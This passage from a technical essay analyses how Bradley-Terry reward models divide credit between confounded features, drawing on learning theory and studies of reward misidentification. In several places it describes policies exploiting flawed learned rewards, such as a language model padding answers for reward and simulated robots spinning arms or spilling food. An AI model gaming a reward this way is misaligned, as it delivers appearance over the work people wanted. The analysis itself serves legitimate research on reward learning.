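| Average of the two | | 0.767 |

A reward model that cannot represent politeness can learn only that correct answers win 76.7% of the time, so it gives accuracy a weight of log(0.767/0.233), or 1.19, little more than half the original 2.197. The weight shrinks because the logistic curve flattens near 1. Politeness can raise the chance of winning only from 0.90 to 0.985, but bluntness can lower it to 0.549. If annotators instead gave ratings equal to the weighted sum, the 2 points added by politeness and the 2 points subtracted by bluntness would cancel, and least squares would recover the weight on accuracy exactly.

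Medical statisticians worry about this because it affects even well-designed experiments. *Making apples from oranges* explains that the odds ratio in a randomized trial changes when the analysis includes a patient characteristic that predicts the outcome, no matter how large the trial is. In an example from *Covariate Adjustment in Bayesian Adaptive Randomized Controlled Trials* (2022), a treatment multiplies the odds of the outcome by 5 in each of two equal-sized groups of patients, but by only 4.1 when the analysis ignores the groups.

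*Noncollapsibility and its role in quantifying confounding bias in logistic regression* finds that the shrinkage grows with the strength of both features and vanishes if either has no effect. *Rothman diagrams* (2023) adds that it can move an estimate towards zero but never past it. In simulations in *Omitted Variables and Misspecified Disturbances in the Logit Model*, leaving out a feature did not bias the estimated effects of the remaining features on the probability of the outcome. In the example above, the smaller weight correctly predicts that accurate answers win 76.7% of the time.

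Cue competition usually lowers the weight on accuracy when the model gains a feature that tends to accompany accuracy. Non-collapsibility has the opposite effect, raising that weight when the added feature is unrelated to accuracy but matters to annotators. The weight of 0.64 that a one-feature model would give to structured answers in the Skywork data may therefore understate the effect of structure with everything else held fixed, even if structure is unrelated to quality.

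Mood warns in *Logistic Regression* that for this reason researchers cannot straightforwardly compare logistic weights between models with different features, or between groups of people. The same caution applies to reward models, where a smaller weight on accuracy may mean that annotators cared less about it, or that the model failed to capture something else they cared about. In either case, reinforcement learning with the same β will push less strongly towards accurate answers.

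### Overexpectation in a logistic unit

Overexpectation is a good test of how closely logistic learning follows the Rescorla-Wagner model. Dawson and Marcia Spetch ran this test in 2005 with a network that had a single logistic output. As Dawson describes, the network first learned to respond to A alone and B alone, and to stay off when neither was present. It then saw A and B together with a target of full response. The Rescorla-Wagner model predicts that both cues will lose strength, but the network's weights did not change.

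If the bias is about −2.2, as in Dawson's other simulations with a null stimulus, each cue needs a weight of about 4.4 to produce a response of 0.9 alone. The two weights and the bias then add up to 6.6, which gives a response of 0.9986 to both cues together, so Dawson's stopping rule ends learning at once. Removing this rule would not produce overexpectation, because the remaining error of 0.0014 is positive and would raise the weights slightly.

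Dawson found several other disagreements between the two models. One is superblocking, in which a new cue C joins A and B after each has been fully trained. The Rescorla-Wagner model predicts that C will become a conditioned inhibitor, because the three cues together overpredict the outcome and all lose strength. With equal saliences, A and B fall from 1 to 0.67 and C falls from 0 to −0.33.

| Procedure | Rescorla-Wagner model | Dawson's logistic network | Animals |
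|---|---|---|---|
| Two trained cues appear together with the outcome | Both weaken | No change | Both weaken |
| A new cue joins two trained cues | New cue becomes an inhibitor | No change | Little evidence of inhibition |
| An inhibitor appears without the outcome | Inhibition fades | Inhibition remains | Inhibition remains |
| A cue appears alone before training | No effect | Learning takes 428 sweeps instead of 421 | Learning is slower |

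The network matches the animals on the last three rows, and the Rescorla-Wagner model matches them on the first. Dawson does not present this as showing that the network is the better model, and the delay in the last row is tiny.

All four disagreements arise because a logistic unit's response always lies between 0 and 1. If the target is 1, the error is positive, so no cue that is present can lose weight. If the target is 0, the error is negative, so an inhibitor cannot recover, and a cue shown alone before training acquires a small negative weight (−0.77 in a typical network). In the Rescorla-Wagner model, by contrast, the summed strength can overshoot the outcome in either direction.

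These results seem to conflict with the proof that the two rules are equivalent. According to Dawson, both rules solve the problem of correcting wrong expectations, but they use different procedures. The Rescorla-Wagner equation changes associative strengths directly and doesn't specify how those strengths produce behaviour. The network has to respond first, and it learns only from errors in its response. If each cue alone is strong enough to produce a correct response, the cues together also produce one, so the network has no error to learn from.

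To support this, Dawson and Spetch replaced the logistic function with a bell-shaped one, which peaks at a moderate total input. Two trained cues together then produced a total beyond the peak, so the unit turned off. The resulting error changed the weights, which left the response to either cue alone below 0.5. The learning rule was otherwise the same, so the output function alone determined whether overexpectation occurred.

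However, the important difference may be where the model measures its error rather than whether it responds. Gluck and Bower's network computed the error from the weighted sum and only afterwards applied a logistic function to turn the sum into a judgement. Such a network would show overexpectation even if it responded on every trial. Dawson's proof for nonlinear units avoids the problem by defining total associative strength as λ times the response. Under that definition, the strengths of two cues no longer add up to the strength of the pair, but the Rescorla-Wagner model produces overexpectation by adding them.

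### Overexpectation with noisy labels

A Bradley-Terry reward model also has a target of 1 for every pair, but the observed preference rate can be below 1. Suppose accuracy and politeness each have a weight of 2.197, learned from separate pairs in which annotators chose the better answer 90% of the time. The developer then adds pairs in which one answer is both accurate and polite and the other is neither. The model predicts that the better answer will win with probability 0.988, because each feature gives it odds of 9 to 1 and the logistic model multiplies them to get 81 to 1.

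If annotators choose the better answer in only 90% of the new pairs, the model's predicted probability of 0.988 is too high. In nine pairs out of ten, the error is 0.012 and both weights rise a little. In the tenth, the annotator chooses the worse answer, both feature differences are −1, and the error is 0.988, so both weights fall a lot. The average error for the better answer is −0.088, so both weights fall overall until they add up to 2.197, or 1.10 each. An answer that is better only in accuracy now wins with probability 0.75 instead of 0.90.

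Annotators could produce such data without any change in their preferences. If they always recognize the better answer but press the wrong button in 10% of pairs, that answer wins 90% of the time whether it is better in one respect or two. The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent a fixed rate of slips, because its predicted error rate falls as the lead grows. In this example, overexpectation occurs whenever the better answer wins less than 98.8% of the new pairs, and above that rate both weights rise.

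As in the Rescorla-Wagner model, the result also depends on whether training continues to include the single-feature pairs. If all three kinds of pair are equally common and the better answer always wins 90% of the time, both weights settle at 1.63. The model then predicts a win probability of 0.84 for pairs with one feature, which is too low, and 0.96 for pairs with two, which is too high. Predicted wins match observed wins for each feature across all its pairs, but not for each kind of pair.

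Superblocking occurs again for the same reason. Suppose that accuracy and politeness have weights of 2.197, length has a weight of zero, and one answer in each new pair is more accurate, more polite and 100 words longer. If that answer wins 90% of the time, all three weights fall by 0.73, so length ends at −0.73. When two answers are otherwise equal, the model now gives the longer one a 0.32 probability of winning, even though the longer answer won 90% of the new pairs.

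## Perfectly confounded features and what the labels cannot decide

If accuracy and length differ by the same amount in every training pair, the labels determine the sum of the two features' weights but not how that sum is split between them. The split depends on the starting weights, the scale of each feature, the optimizer and any penalty on large weights, none of which is evidence about what the annotators were judging.

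### Why only the sum matters

Suppose that the correct answer in every pair is also exactly 100 words longer, so d_B always equals d_A. Politeness may differ in any way. The preferred response then leads by

w·d = w_A d_A + w_B d_B + w_C d_C = (w_A + w_B) d_A + w_C d_C

The likelihood, which is the probability the model gives to all the labels together, is a product of one factor, σ(w·d), for each pair. The weights on accuracy and length enter every factor only through their sum, so two reward models with the same sum and the same weight on politeness give the same probability to every possible set of labels. No method that uses only these labels can favour one model over the other, so the separate weights are not identifiable.

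If annotators choose the correct, longer answer 90% of the time and the answers are equally polite, the best sum of the accuracy and length weights is 2.197. The two weights could be 2.197 and 0, 0 and 2.197, or 5 and −2.803, although a model with the last pair penalizes length heavily.

More pairs of the same kind don't help separate the two weights, because the likelihood of each pair depends only on their sum. After a million pairs, the standard error of the sum is about 0.003, but the difference between the weights could still be anything. Held-out pairs of the same kind don't help either, since all models with the same sum score equally well on them.

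Reward models that write critiques can also make correct choices with flawed reasoning. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models that critique both responses before choosing one. In 20% to 30% of the correct choices, the critique was flawed when judged against human critiques. This mismatch was rare on mathematics problems, where faulty reasoning seldom leads to the right answer, whereas a guess between two responses is right half the time.

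### The null space of the feature differences

The argument extends to any number of features. Let D be the matrix of feature differences, with one row per pair and one column per feature, so that Dw is the vector of leads. If a vector v satisfies Dv = 0, then D(w + cv) = Dw for every number c. Moving the weights along v therefore changes no lead, and so no probability or loss. The set of all such vectors is the null space of D. In the example, it contains (1, −1, 0), the direction that raises the weight on accuracy and lowers the weight on length by the same amount. A feature that is always equal in both responses is a simpler case, because its column of D is all zeros.

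Gradient descent never moves the weights along the null space. Each update is a multiple of a pair's d, or a sum of such multiples. Since v·d = 0 for every pair, v·w keeps its initial value however long training lasts and whatever the labels are. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the same proof for least squares. It carries over to the Bradley-Terry loss because their updates differ only in the size of the error that multiplies d.

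The differences don't have to be equal. If the correct answer is always 200 words longer, as in the pair about the bread, the labels determine only w_A + 2w_B, and the null space contains (2, −1, 0). Confounding can also involve three features when no two of them always vary together. Suppose the training pairs have these differences:

| Accuracy | Length | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
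| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The difference in politeness is always half the sum of the differences in accuracy and length. Adding 1 to the weights on accuracy and length and subtracting 2 from the weight on politeness therefore leaves the model's predictions for these pairs unchanged. A developer who checked the features two at a time could miss this dependence.

Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, prove a necessary and sufficient condition for identifying a reward model's parameters. For a linear reward without further constraints, it requires as many linearly independent feature differences as there are weights. In one of their examples, two comparisons identify two weights. Comparing an item that has both features with an item that has neither determines the sum of the weights, and comparing an item that has only the first feature with an item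 that has only the second determines their difference. No chain of comparisons connects the two pairs, but none is needed because the items share the same weights.

When the condition fails, Li and Xu obtain a unique answer by removing the part of the weights that lies in the null space, which leaves every choice probability in the data unchanged. In the example, this convention gives accuracy and length equal weights, so their equality is not a finding about the annotators.

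Guarantees about learned rewards have the same limit. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) measures the error in the weights by its effect on the compared pairs, plus a small term for the size of the error. An error along the null space contributes only through that small term.

### What determines the split

In the cases below, annotators choose the correct, longer answer 90% of the time, so training brings the total lead to 2.197 points.

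If both weights start at zero and the features have the same scale, every update changes the two weights equally, and each ends at 1.10. If the length weight starts at 1 and the accuracy weight at 0, gradient descent preserves that gap, and they end at 1.60 and 0.60. In blocking, earlier training creates such a gap by raising one feature's weight first.

Overshadowing comes from scale. If we triple the scale of length, its difference is 3 whenever the difference in accuracy is 1. Its weight then grows three times as fast, and in the prediction that weight is multiplied by a difference three times as large. Length therefore contributes nine times as much as accuracy, 1.98 points compared with 0.22.

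Adam rescales each weight's step, which removes the first factor of 3. The two weights therefore grow equally, and length contributes three times as much as accuracy (1.65 points against 0.55). Unlike plain gradient descent, Adam moves the weights along the null space here, because equal steps in both weights are not at right angles to the direction of no effect, (3, −1).

The ratio of three requires zero starting weights and gradients that are large compared with Adam's constant ε. Fan and Szepesvári show that Adam's updates become proportional to the gradient once gradients are small compared with ε, which is 10⁻⁸ by default in PyTorch. With unanimous labels, the error doesn't fall to that level until the lead is about 18 points, far more than one pass usually produces. Batch size doesn't affect the ratio, because the gradients of perfectly confounded features have the same ratio in every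 pair.

A penalty on large weights can also determine how the weight is split between the features. An L2 penalty adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss, and an L1 penalty adds a multiple of the sum of their absolute values. Zhao compares them on the equation x₁ + 2x₂ = 1, which has the same form as the bread example with a target of 1. The solution with the smallest L2 penalty is (0.2, 0.4), so accuracy contributes 0.2 of the total and length contributes 0.8. The solution with the smallest L1 penalty is (0, 0.5), so length contributes the whole total. If the two features have the same scale, L2 divides the weight equally, while the L1 penalty is the same for every split in which neither weight is negative.

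An L2 penalty also erases the initial gap, because it shrinks every weight on every update. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.01 times half the sum of squared weights, the gap between the weights of two equally scaled features halves about every 690 updates.

The split between confounded features can also depend on how the weights are parameterised. Zhao analyses models in which each weight is the square of a trainable number, a very simple two-layer network. If the weights start small, gradient descent on these numbers approaches the L1 solution without any penalty. In the bread example, if each weight starts at 0.01, length supplies 95% of a 2.197-point lead, compared with 80% under ordinary gradient descent from zero.

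In a Bayesian analysis, the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. The likelihood is constant along the null space, so for any given sum, the posterior distribution of the split is the same as its prior distribution. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) describes a normal prior as adding the same amount of information in every direction, and along the null space the prior is the only source of information.

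Suppose the two weights have independent normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Before any labels, the sum and the difference of the weights each have a standard deviation of 1.41. After 1,000 pairs, the standard deviation of the sum is about 0.1, while that of the difference is still 1.41.

### A short, accurate answer against a long, inaccurate one

The split between w_A and w_B matters when the reward model scores a pair in which the two features conflict. If the correct answer is 100 words shorter than the wrong one, and both features are measured on their original scale, its reward exceeds the wrong one's by w_A − w_B, which the training pairs could not determine.

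| What determines the split | Points from accuracy in training | Points from length in training | Correct answer wins when shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero start, equal scales | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| Length starts 1 point ahead | 0.60 | 1.60 | 0.27 |
| Length at triple scale, Adam | 0.55 | 1.65 | 0.25 |
| Length at triple scale, gradient descent | 0.22 | 1.98 | 0.15 |
| Length at triple scale, tiny L1 penalty | 0 | 2.20 | 0.10 |

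With equal weights, the two answers receive the same reward. During reinforcement learning, a language model could then gain as much reward by adding 100 words as by getting the answer right, and adding words is usually easier. In the other rows, the wrong answer receives more reward because each row gives length an advantage. If accuracy had the same advantages instead, the right answer would receive more. All five models fit the training labels equally well.

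The Bayesian calculation also gives the correct answer an average chance of 0.50, but the 95% interval for the difference between the weights runs from −2.8 to 2.8, so the true chance could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.94. An ordinary reward model would give only a score difference of zero, as it would for two answers that annotators really do like equally.

### Nearly perfect confounding

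Real features seldom vary together in every pair. A few exceptions are enough to make the weights identifiable, but the estimate may still be poor. Shen and colleagues give the Fisher information for the linear Bradley-Terry model, which measures how precisely the data determine the weights:

I = sum over pairs of p(1 − p) d dᵀ

Here p is the probability that the first response wins. In a pair where the correct answer is also longer, the lead depends on w_A + w_B. In an exception, where the correct answer is 100 words shorter, the lead depends on w_A − w_B. The information about w_A − w_B is therefore the number of exceptions times p(1 − p), however many other pairs there are.

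Suppose annotators care only about accuracy and choose the correct answer 90% of the time, so the true weights are 2.197 for accuracy and 0 for the other feature. The table assumes 10,000 pairs. Its last column gives the average result of one pass through the pairs, starting from zero weights, with one pair per update and a learning rate of 0.1.

| Exceptions | Information about w_A − w_B | Standard error | Correct answer wins when shorter, after one pass |
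|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Unlimited | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.05 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 90 | 0.11 | 0.90 |

The standard error of the sum is only about 0.03 in every row. To estimate the contrast with a standard error of 0.1, a developer would need about 1,100 exceptions. If one pair in 1,000 is an exception, the developer would need about 1.1 million pairs.

The standard error for ten exceptions is unreliable. Li and Xu point out that positive information does not guarantee a finite estimate, because the collected labels may be separable. Here there is a 35% chance that annotators choose the correct answer in all ten exceptions, which would make the best estimate of the contrast infinite.

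Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, make the same distinction between perfect correlation, where separating the effects is impossible, and strong correlation, where it takes a lot of data. They trained reward models on artificial labels that gave a quarter of the weight to truthfulness and three quarters to following instructions. As the correlation between the two qualities rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new pairs of the same kind fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, but accuracy on pairs where the correlation was negative fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. An ordinary held-out test would have missed most of this drop in accuracy. In the full data set, UltraFeedback, the correlation is 0.63.

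### Predictive weights and causes

A weight can be identifiable without measuring a cause. Suppose annotators care only about whether an answer includes a worked example. In every pair one answer has an example, and annotators choose it 90% of the time. That answer is 100 words longer in 80% of the pairs and 100 words shorter in the rest. If the reward model can represent only length, it learns from pairs in which the longer answer wins with probability

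0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

The weight on length settles at 1.05, and with enough pairs its standard error becomes tiny. The weight is correct for predicting preferences between answers of this kind, because the unmeasured example made answers both longer and more popular. But if a language model pads an answer with 100 empty words, the reward rises by 1.05 points while the annotators' opinion stays the same.

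Kobalczyk and van der Schaar list assumptions that together justify a causal reading:

- The recorded label is the choice the annotator would make for that pair.
- Nothing unmeasured affects both which pairs an annotator sees and which response the annotator prefers.
- Every combination of relevant features has some chance of appearing.

The last assumption, which rules out perfect confounding, can hold while the second fails. In the paper's example, medical experts ask specialized questions, receive answers full of jargon, and like jargon more than other users do. A reward model that doesn't account for who is asking could learn to score jargon higher for everyone. The assumptions are sufficient but not necessary for a causal reading, so their failure doesn't prove that reading wrong.

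In a simulation of this problem, some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and the reward models received the annotator's aim as an input. When each group saw only its own kind of prompt, three model designs scored just below 55% on pairings of an aim with the other group's kind of prompt, where guessing would give 50%. One design included a training objective meant to remove information about the kind of prompt. All three improved when the training data included some of these pairings.

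Sometimes length does affect the labels. Suppose a developer takes pairs of equally accurate answers, lengthens one answer in each pair at random by 100 words, and finds that annotators choose the longer one 60% of the time. The weight on the extra 100 words is then log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Because the lengthening was random, this weight is identifiable and measures a causal effect. The developer may still want it to be zero, perhaps because the annotators treat length as a sign of effort. More labels from the same annotators would only confirm the 0.41 and could not settle the developer's disagreement with them about what makes an answer good.

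### Reward, attention and defaults

Annotators might also disagree with their own labels if they had time to think. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models each choice as

log-odds = default + attention × reward difference

The reward difference is the one an annotator would find after considering everything relevant. Attention is zero or more, and a low value means the annotator mostly misses that difference. The default covers habits such as choosing the first response shown or a familiar format.

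Xing proves that choices alone cannot separate the three quantities. Pick any rewards and any levels of attention, and set each pair's default to whatever remains of the observed log-odds. The model then reproduces every choice probability exactly. For example, if annotators choose a short, correct answer over a long, wrong one 60% of the time, the log-odds are 0.405, and all of these explanations fit:

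| Explanation | Reward difference | Attention | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer is slightly better | 0.405 | 1 | 0 |
| It is much better, but few annotators notice | 4.05 | 0.1 | 0 |
| It is worse on reflection, but habit favours it | −1 | 1 | 1.405 |

A Bayesian prior, a larger network or more labels of the same kind cannot fix this, because the likelihood is again the same for every explanation. The Fisher information for a single pair has rank one, so a label provides information about the total log-odds but not about its separate parts.

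The result assumes that choices follow the equation, that the learner sees only choices, and that attention and defaults can take any values for each pair. The third assumption matters most because it allows three unknowns for each observed probability. Without defaults, the learner can tell from the choices which of two compared responses is better, if annotators favour one of them, but not by how much. If attention is also the same for every pair, the rewards are identifiable up to a common scale and a constant. Xing takes the equation as an assumption motivated by economic theory, which supports the same form only under narrower conditions.

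Some evidence suggests that attention does vary. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle, and their sensitivity to the same difference varied sixfold. The task involved perception rather than preferences, so it shows only that such variation is possible. Xing also found that votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two language models, contained more cycles (such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A) than chance would explain if every model had a single score. Uneven attention would produce such cycles, but so could pooling votes from different people and prompts.

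A good fit doesn't rule out that annotators are relying on defaults. If they have a fixed liking for long answers and their attention is constant, the Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly by adding that liking to the reward. Length then has a well-determined weight, as in the experiment with randomly lengthened answers, but we can't tell from the labels whether annotators would endorse that liking on reflection.

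A similar problem affects models that estimate how much opinions about each response vary. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that its Gaussian model gives the same choice probabilities when all the rewards and their standard deviations double. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the absolute scale of the rewards and standard deviations.

### Can a network's biases choose the right feature?

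One reply to the non-identifiability proof is that large networks favor some of the solutions that fit their data over others. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) points out that any learner's data are consistent with many solutions, so the learner needs some bias to arrive at one. Pretrained networks can have very different biases from networks trained from scratch. A language model pretrained on a lot of text about what makes answers good may represent correctness clearly and give it most of the credit, even if the preference data never separate correctness from length.

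This is a good reason to doubt that confounded data must produce a bad reward model. The proof shows only that the labels don't determine the split, which could still be a good one. But a helpful bias is not guaranteed. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives the result of fine-tuning for a simple class of networks and finds that pretraining influences the chosen solution in some cases but not others, depending partly on the relative scale of the initial weights in different layers. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) cites work by Kawata and colleagues in which varied training data led a network to a general mechanism, while less varied data led it to a shortcut based on position. Perfectly confounded pairs lack the variety needed to separate accuracy from length.

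The reply also does not solve the central problem. If two groups of annotators have the same error rate, but one judges only accuracy and the other only length, their labels on perfectly confounded pairs have the same distribution. Given the same labels and random seed, training produces the same reward model for both groups. If the network's biases favour accuracy, the model learns what the first group was judging but not what the second was. It succeeds with the first group because its biases match their aim, and nothing in the training data could reveal a mismatch.

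Such a match may be common for accuracy, because most developers want it. It is less dependable for length or politeness, where one developer may want more and another less. Checking for a match requires other evidence, such as comparisons in which the features conflict.

The same thought experiment shows the limits of cue competition as an explanation of credit. Starting weights, scales and the shared error would divide the credit between accuracy and length identically for both groups, although all of it should go to accuracy for one group and to length for the other.

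## Feature competition in neural networks and trained reward models

Features compete in neural networks much as they do in the linear model, and the clearest evidence is for overshadowing. Evidence from language reward models is less direct, because a bias toward long or structured answers can also come from the labels or the pretrained model. Networks also learn their features during training, so an easily learned feature can keep others from forming at all.

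### A brightness cue in pictures of cats and dogs

In *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) brightened every dog picture in a training set and darkened every cat picture. They trained a standard deep network to tell the animals apart, then tested it on altered and unaltered pictures.

| Pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Altered, used in training | 100% |
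| Altered, held out | 100% |
| Unaltered, held out | 43.2% |

Guessing would give about 50%. Whiskers and ears were still visible in the training pictures, but the network made no effective use of them. Tachet des Combes and colleagues named this effect gradient starvation, because a feature that already predicts the label shrinks the gradient the network needs to learn about the others.

They also proved a limit on such learning, under strong simplifying assumptions, for a network with one hidden layer. One feature appears in every example of a class, and another appears in only a fraction f of them. Neither appears in the other class, so each is a perfect sign of its class. Training stops once the network gives every example of the class a probability of at least p. For an example with only the rarer feature, the network's probability is then at most

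σ(f × log(p / (1 − p)))

| Share of examples with the rarer feature | Limit when training stops at 0.99 | Limit when training stops at 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 20% | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| 1% | 0.51 | 0.52 |

A rare feature gets fewer updates, so it would lag even without competition. Suppose that in the linear model f is 10%, both weights start at zero, and training stops at 0.99. If each feature had its own prediction error, the rarer one alone would reach a probability of 0.90. With a shared error it reaches only 0.60, so competition accounts for most of the shortfall.

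The picture experiment resembles overshadowing, since brightness and shape occurred together from the start. Tachet des Combes and colleagues explain the result by frequency: brightness separated the classes in every picture, whereas any one detail of an animal's shape appeared in fewer. But the brightness change also affected the whole picture, which probably gave it a larger scale, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of scale and frequency. It also doesn't show that the network learned nothing about shape. The network could have learned a small but useful weight on whiskers, with an effect smaller than that of natural differences in brightness between the unaltered pictures.

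### Gradient starvation as a theorem

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) illustrates the effect with points that form two crescents, one for each class. When no straight line could separate the crescents, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and the vertical position. When the crescents were shifted slightly so that a line could separate them by a narrow margin, the network used almost only the horizontal position. Longer training, a penalty on large weights and a switch to Adam did not restore the curved boundary.

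The paper's theorem applies to very wide networks, whose output stays close to a linear function of their weights during training. It starts from a matrix in which each row holds the gradient of the network's output on one training example with respect to every weight, with the sign reversed for one class. The singular value decomposition splits this matrix into separate directions, which the paper calls features, each with its own strength. One feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second.

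For two features, the theorem shows that the stronger starves the weaker under these conditions:

- The network minimizes cross-entropy plus a penalty on squared weights.
- The features have unequal strengths.
- The features are coupled, meaning that the same training examples contain some of each.

If each example contained only one feature, learning about one would not affect the other. When examples contain both features, the stronger one reduces the error on examples that the weaker one could also have helped classify.

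The Bradley-Terry loss has the same form, so the result also applies to a reward model that is close to linear in its weights. Each row of the matrix is then the difference between the reward gradients of the preferred and rejected responses.

Gradient starvation resembles overshadowing because a stronger feature reduces what the network learns about a weaker one. However, overshadowing in the Rescorla-Wagner model depends on where learning starts and on which cue gains strength faster before the error reaches zero, whereas the theorem describes the minimum of a penalized loss, which is the same for every starting point. The theorem also concerns only directions that can be distinguished using the training data, so it does not determine how credit is divided between perfectly confounded features. A starved feature therefore differs from an unidentifiable one because the existing data contain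 evidence about it.

### Features that never form

Both analyses simplify how a network builds its features. In a network with one hidden layer, the update to a first-layer weight is the prediction error times the hidden unit's output weight times the input. Once brightness has made the error small, the updates that would build a whisker detector are therefore small too. A linear model can quickly correct a neglected weight if the developer adds suitable examples, but a network without the detector has to build it first. Tachet des Combes and colleagues also show that a common type of hidden unit stops learning once it outputs zero for every example.

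Depth also reduces the effect of input size on learning speed. In the equation for a class represented by one repeated example, tripling the input's size makes learning nine times as fast in a linear model, but only three times as fast with one hidden layer and about 1.7 times as fast with three. But learning in networks with hidden layers speeds up as the output grows, so an early advantage compounds.

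Reward models start from language models that already represent many features, so the difficulty of building feature detectors should matter less for them. It matters more in the earlier preference-learning experiments, which used small networks with random starting weights.

### Preference learning for simulated robots

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) was the first systematic study of how learned rewards come to depend on the wrong features. The researchers recorded simulated robots performing tasks with different amounts of random movement and labelled the recordings using a known true reward. They then fitted a neural reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss and used reinforcement learning to train a policy (a rule for choosing actions) on the learned reward.

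| Task | Reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 0.966 | 0.100 | 0.827 |
| Feeding a patient | 0.976 | 0.603 | 0.990 |
| Scratching an itch | 0.928 | 0.013 | 0.970 |

In all three tasks, the reward model scored the worse policy above the better one. For the reaching arm, it gave the worse policy 45.0 and the better one 3.4. Reinforcement learning had therefore found behaviour with a high learned reward, and the fault lay in the reward model.

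Each reward model was trained on 52,326 comparisons, which were all the possible pairs of 324 recordings. The data are less varied than the number of comparisons suggests, because they contain at most 323 linearly independent differences between recordings, far fewer than the about 10,000 weights in the reward network for the reaching task.

**Distractor features.** Eight of the 13 inputs in the reaching task, including the arm's angular velocity, had no effect on the true reward. In the recordings, high velocity happened to coincide with slightly higher reward, and the reward model learned to favour it. The policy then folded the arm and spun it much faster than in the recordings. Removing the distractors greatly improved the policy, and performance fell almost in proportion to the number left in.

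Comparing learning with and without extra cues is close to a test for overshadowing, but Tien and colleagues measured the policy's performance, not how much the reward model had learned about the true features. A small weight on velocity could ruin the policy even if the reward model still gave full weight to the distance to the target.

Removing distractors did not help in the feeding task, where the main problem was nearly perfect confounding involving a relevant input. In most recordings, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front, so its position along one axis nearly always matched its distance from the mouth. The reward model learned to reward movement along that axis, and the robot moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

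**Label noise.** Tien and colleagues tested four kinds of imperfect labelling, in which a simulated annotator chose according to Bradley-Terry probabilities, gave less weight to earlier moments, skipped pairs in which both performances were poor, or reversed 10% of the labels at random. Policies got much worse while accuracy on held-out pairs stayed high. When the annotator chose probabilistically, only about 3% of the labels were wrong, yet using more comparisons seemed to make the policy worse.

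Probabilistic choices don't cause this harm in a linear model with the right features, because they are what the Bradley-Terry model assumes. The damage seems to come from how the network generalizes its reward to new situations. In the feeding task, Tien and colleagues measured the distance between each learned reward and the true one. In the kinds of situation used to train the reward model, the distance was smaller with noisy labels (0.136) than with perfect ones (0.165). In the situations that the policies reached, it was larger with noisy labels (0.164, compared with 0.130 for perfect ones).

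**Partial observability.** In a separate set of feeding runs, the policy succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward model could observe everything that affected the labels. When the reward model could not observe the food, success fell to 4.0%. A policy with the same limited view succeeded 99.0% of the time if it trained on the true reward. The incomplete reward model gave extra weight to the spoon's position and to irrelevant arm movements, so the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. As with the hidden worked example in the previous section, the model attributed the effect of a feature it could not represent to features it could.

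The itch-scratching reward failed even with perfect labels, no distractors and every relevant input visible. It improved greatly when the researchers added an input that recorded whether a scratch had occurred. The network could in principle have computed this from the contact position, the previous position and the force. A feature that must be computed from several inputs may behave like a cue of low salience, because simpler features can reduce the error before the network learns it.

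Results were better on a simulated running task, where the true reward depends mainly on forward speed, which was one of the inputs. With enough comparisons, the reward model no longer scored the worse policy clearly above the better one.

### Variation between runs and the effect of more labels

When the labels barely distinguish two features, the random starting weights may determine which one the model relies on. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, found large differences between runs, which fits this explanation. They built six small grid worlds with misleading cues. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and settles when it stops. If the recordings show an agent walking straight to the goal and stopping there, still water predicts success, although the water also settles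 if the agent stops anywhere else. In the other three, the goal has a typical position or colour in 90% of the training environments.

In a task that combined the glass of water with lava to avoid, standard preference learning gave an average return of 8.70 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 12.83. The best method in the study averaged 17.65, so the task was learnable. Chen and colleagues attribute the differences between methods mainly to how often a run learned the misleading goal. The runs may also have used different comparisons, so their starting weights may not explain all of the variation between them.

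More labels help little if they repeat the same confounding. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, include a standard Bradley-Terry baseline for a robot that should handle the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always red in the picking task and always blue in the placing task. They trained a single reward model on both tasks, then swapped the colours.

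| Comparisons per task | Accuracy with colours swapped, picking | Accuracy with colours swapped, placing |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.573 | 0.667 |
| 500 | 0.627 | 0.760 |
| 1,000 | 0.600 | 0.820 |
| 2,000 | 0.693 | 0.767 |

Using ten times as many comparisons raised accuracy by only 12 and 10 percentage points. With the original colours, 1,000 comparisons per task were enough to reach accuracies of 0.953 and 1.000.

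A reward based on size fits both tasks, but so does one that favours red when picking and blue when placing. No training comparison separates these two rewards, so the difference between them is an unidentified direction. Accuracies above 0.5 suggest that the learned reward depended partly on size, but the network's biases, not the labels, must have determined how much.

### Blocking and salience in maze-solving agents

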